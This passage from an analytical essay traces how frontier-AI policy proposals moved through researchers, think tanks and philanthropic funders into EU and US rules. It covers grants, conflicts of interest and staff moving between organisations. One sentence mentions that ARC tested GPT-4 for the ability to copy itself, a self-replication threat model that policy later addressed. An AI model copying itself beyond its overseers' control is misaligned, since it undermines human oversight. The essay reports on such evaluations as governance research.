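|---|---|
| Write standards with companies, academics and civil society | The EU Code of Practice; US states mostly let companies choose their own standards |
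| Give regulators information, and protect whistleblowers | Biden's reporting duties, revoked in 2025; disclosure duties in the EU and California, which also protects whistleblowers |
| Let an authority punish violations | Fines of up to 3% of turnover in the EU and $1 million in California |
| License the release, and possibly the development, of frontier models | None |
| Assess dangerous capabilities and how controllable a model is | Required by the EU Code; California makes companies describe their approach |
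| Bring in outside experts | The default under the EU Code; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028; a summary in California |
| Match release decisions to the assessed risk | Company safety frameworks, which the EU Code and three states also require |
| Keep assessing models after release | Incident reporting and updated risk reports, but little continuous monitoring |
| Be able to withdraw a model quickly | A shutdown duty in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed and now recommends in a stronger form |
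| Avoid large jumps in capability | None, though Amodei and Newsom proposed related limits in 2026 |
| Protect models from theft | A duty in the EU; California makes companies describe their protections |

The table shows that the paper's ideas did well, but not that the paper was responsible. Several were already in circulation. Brundage and colleagues had recommended outside auditing in 2020, and Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. Anderljung and colleagues quoted RAND's president, Jason Matheny, as saying "I think we need a licensing regime", and cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading labs should commission outside audits and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

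The paper's advice on release decisions shows how hard it can be to find the origin of an idea. It had four grades:

- A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions.
- If the tests left notable uncertainty, the developer would watch the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards, such as identity checks on its users.
- A model with severe risks that nobody could reliably contain would stay unreleased, and the developer would consider deleting it.

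The developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months.

Two months later, Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which also had graded levels, tests every three months and a provision to consider deleting a dangerous model. Clark had commented on the July paper, so Anthropic could have taken these details from it. But three months is an ordinary interval for a company, and ARC Evals was developing its own template around the same time. Christiano, who supplied much of that template, had co-written the May paper with three of the July paper's six lead authors. These people could have shared ideas privately before publishing, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

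Licensing is the clearest failure. Anderljung and colleagues thought it justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers too much. They compared a licence to release a model with the approval needed to sell a drug. In spring 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett made a similar comparison, saying that models might have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug", as the advocacy group Encode reported. He could have thought of it without the 2023 paper, and the order that Trump signed in June expressly did not authorise licensing.

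### One foundation and its grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest known funder of several organisations in this history. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away about $7 billion across all causes, including global health and animal welfare, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

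| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Redwood Research, which studies AI safety | $36 million | November 2025 |
| RAND | At least $32 million | 2023–2025 |
| GovAI | At least $15.8 million | 2020–June 2025 |
| Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in government | $2.9 million | Start-up funding |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.5 million | March and November 2022 |

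The GovAI figure combines ten grants listed by Open Philanthropy, including $50,532 for a workshop on compute strategy, and a later award listed in *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The Washington Examiner reported the CSET figure and wrote that the centre depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy at the time. The Horizon figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

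RAND received the money in six gifts. The first, of $5.5 million, came in April 2023, the month Matheny recommended reporting duties to the Senate. Good Ventures wrote in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* that Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House, had impressed Open Philanthropy. The second, of $10.5 million, came in October, the month Biden signed his executive order. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, the October money went to policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund.

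None of these records names a policy that RAND had to support. This is weak evidence of independence, because a funder that picks a leader whose views it knows has little need to give instructions. The dates are also weak evidence that the funder influenced RAND, because RAND staff had already done their work on Biden's order by the time of the October gift.

The foundation's link to METR is weaker. It gave ARC general support for AI alignment research while METR's evaluators were still a team within ARC. After the team separated, its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR does not name Coefficient among its main supporters, but says it has many others.

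### Ties to Anthropic and promises of independence

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but the charity holding the shares has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

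Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, co-founded Open Philanthropy. METR disclosed in *Holden Karnofsky* that he advised it without pay while he was the foundation's director of AI strategy. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

The research groups have their own rules on conflicts of interest. In an early statement, *Conflict of Interest*, GovAI said that most of its money came from Open Philanthropy and that it took none from for-profit organisations. Its founder, Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind. GovAI asked people with a strong conflict not to take part in a decision or give an opinion on it.

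METR has tightened its rules on donations as AI companies' employees have become richer. Writing as METR's head, Barnes said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would consider donations from company employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

A rule against direct gifts may not keep AI company employees' money from reaching METR, because METR accepts grants from pooled funds, to which employees could in principle give. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient.) The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of frontier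 AI was coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Berger also argued that philanthropy should build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. In 2025 Coefficient had conceded that it held a "concentrated share" of charitable funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

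Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how Eric Schmidt's charitable initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid some staff in Biden's White House science office. Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was heavily invested in AI companies.

### People who changed employers

When ARC Evals (now METR) published its template for responsible scaling policies in September 2023, it predicted that regulators would benefit both from the policies and from being able to hire people who had carried them out.

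Christiano himself moved within months, and by April 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US testing institute. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion article, presented him as part of a "pipeline" that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were building into the administration. Berger later described much the same process as a benefit, since regulators could hire experts whom philanthropy had supported. Christiano brought the institute rare experience of testing models. But he also had a conflict of interest to manage, because he had helped design the template for Anthropic's safety policy and the institute went on to test Anthropic's models.

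Horizon's fellows are a more organised example. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of a Politico investigation. An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that Horizon was separate and denied that the foundation had a role in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows.

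Karnofsky has worked on if-then commitments as a funder, a think tank author and a company official. He helped METR with responsible scaling policies while at Open Philanthropy in 2023 and wrote his Carnegie paper in September 2024. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, which Ziosi helped write, lists 18 writers and advisers. Six had new employers by the time it appeared:

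- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group behind SB 53, had left Carnegie for Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, had gone from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI.
- Alasdair Phillips-Robins of Carnegie and Stephen Clare, who had been independent, had joined Coefficient Giving.
- Michael Chen had moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires.
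- Marta Ziosi had moved from Oxford to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute.

According to the report, Cuéllar, Ball, Phillips-Robins, Clare and Chen finished their work on it before moving jobs. Chen's move gives the report's advice an unusually direct route into practice. Cuéllar, who shaped California's approach, joined a company that has to comply with it. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this kind of risk in 2023 and suggested cooling-off periods before former regulators work for the companies they regulated. Such a rule would not normally cover think tank staff, even those who had influenced a law.

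### Three explanations

The same people, papers and grants can support quite different accounts:

- Outside experts supplied ideas that officials lacked.
- Companies used friendly research bodies to obtain rules they could live with.
- One community, spread across companies, nonprofits and governments, developed the ideas together, so they have no single origin.

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of health and transport policy in Washington, describes policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and wait for a moment when politicians want one. He also thought it was rarely useful to look for the first person to have an idea, because every source turns out to have an earlier one.

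Researchers' proposals tended to appear most often in subjects where governments had little experience, as we would expect if officials mainly lacked ideas. A model's ability to copy itself, which ARC had tested for in GPT-4, appeared in the White House commitments and the British institute's first plans. EU officials, by contrast, could copy deadlines for incident reports from existing medical device law. But experts and officials were not entirely separate groups, since Matheny had worked in the White House before he advised it from RAND.

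According to the partisan site Liberty Nation, one researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key parts of Biden's order instead of helping with the administration's own priorities. Kingdon would have considered this normal for policy entrepreneurs. Whether it was improper depends on what RAND disclosed and whether officials could judge the advice for themselves.

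Some evidence supports the view that companies were in control. The laws kept mostly disclosure duties, which companies could accept, and left out licensing. But licensing was also the measure that critics most often called a gift to large companies. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, another partisan account of Politico's reporting, relates the AI researcher Deborah Raji's objection that only some firms could cope with licensing, which would entrench existing monopolies. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to entrench its own position, Altman probably wouldn't have turned against it in 2025.

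OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, although the bill's outside audits and limits on releasing dangerous models resembled what its own staff had helped propose a year earlier. Employees could evidently put their names to ideas that their company would later oppose. Companies could also influence policy without a think tank. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading Trump, in May 2026, not to sign the first version of his AI order. Companies seem to have influenced which proposals survived more than which ones researchers wrote.

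The Washington Examiner made a more specific accusation about Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, who came to the White House from CSET, helped design controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. But a company's support for an existing rule does not show that it got the rule adopted. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

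A shared community explains how the proposals were written much better than it explains why they were adopted. It accounts for the overlapping author lists, the common funder and the similar details in texts published weeks apart. But the same community also produced the windfall clause and the case for licensing, which were not widely adopted.

At least one of these ideas can be traced in large part to one person. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the content of responsible scaling policies, and nobody has disputed this. People in the community also disagreed about policy, and ARC Evals noted that its own staff had different views on regulation and pauses.

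### Evidence that could separate them

The published text of *Frontier AI Regulation* does not show whether company staff weakened the sections on licensing and enforcement or helped to strengthen them, since either could have led to the same wording. Early drafts with each author's comments would show which happened.

The White House's drafting files would be the most useful documents for judging RAND's influence on Biden's order. If officials had chosen the Defense Production Act and a compute threshold before they asked RAND for wording, RAND was giving technical help, but the case for outside influence would be much stronger if RAND's draft came first.

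Letters between Open Philanthropy and its grantees could show whether the foundation asked for work on particular policies or mostly funded people and let them choose what to work on. A grant that ended after the recipient took a position the foundation disliked would be especially useful evidence.

Governments with few links to this network offer another test, though many of them can copy California's or the EU's laws. The best cases would be ones in which officials worked out similar rules before those laws existed, from their own experience regulating other industries.
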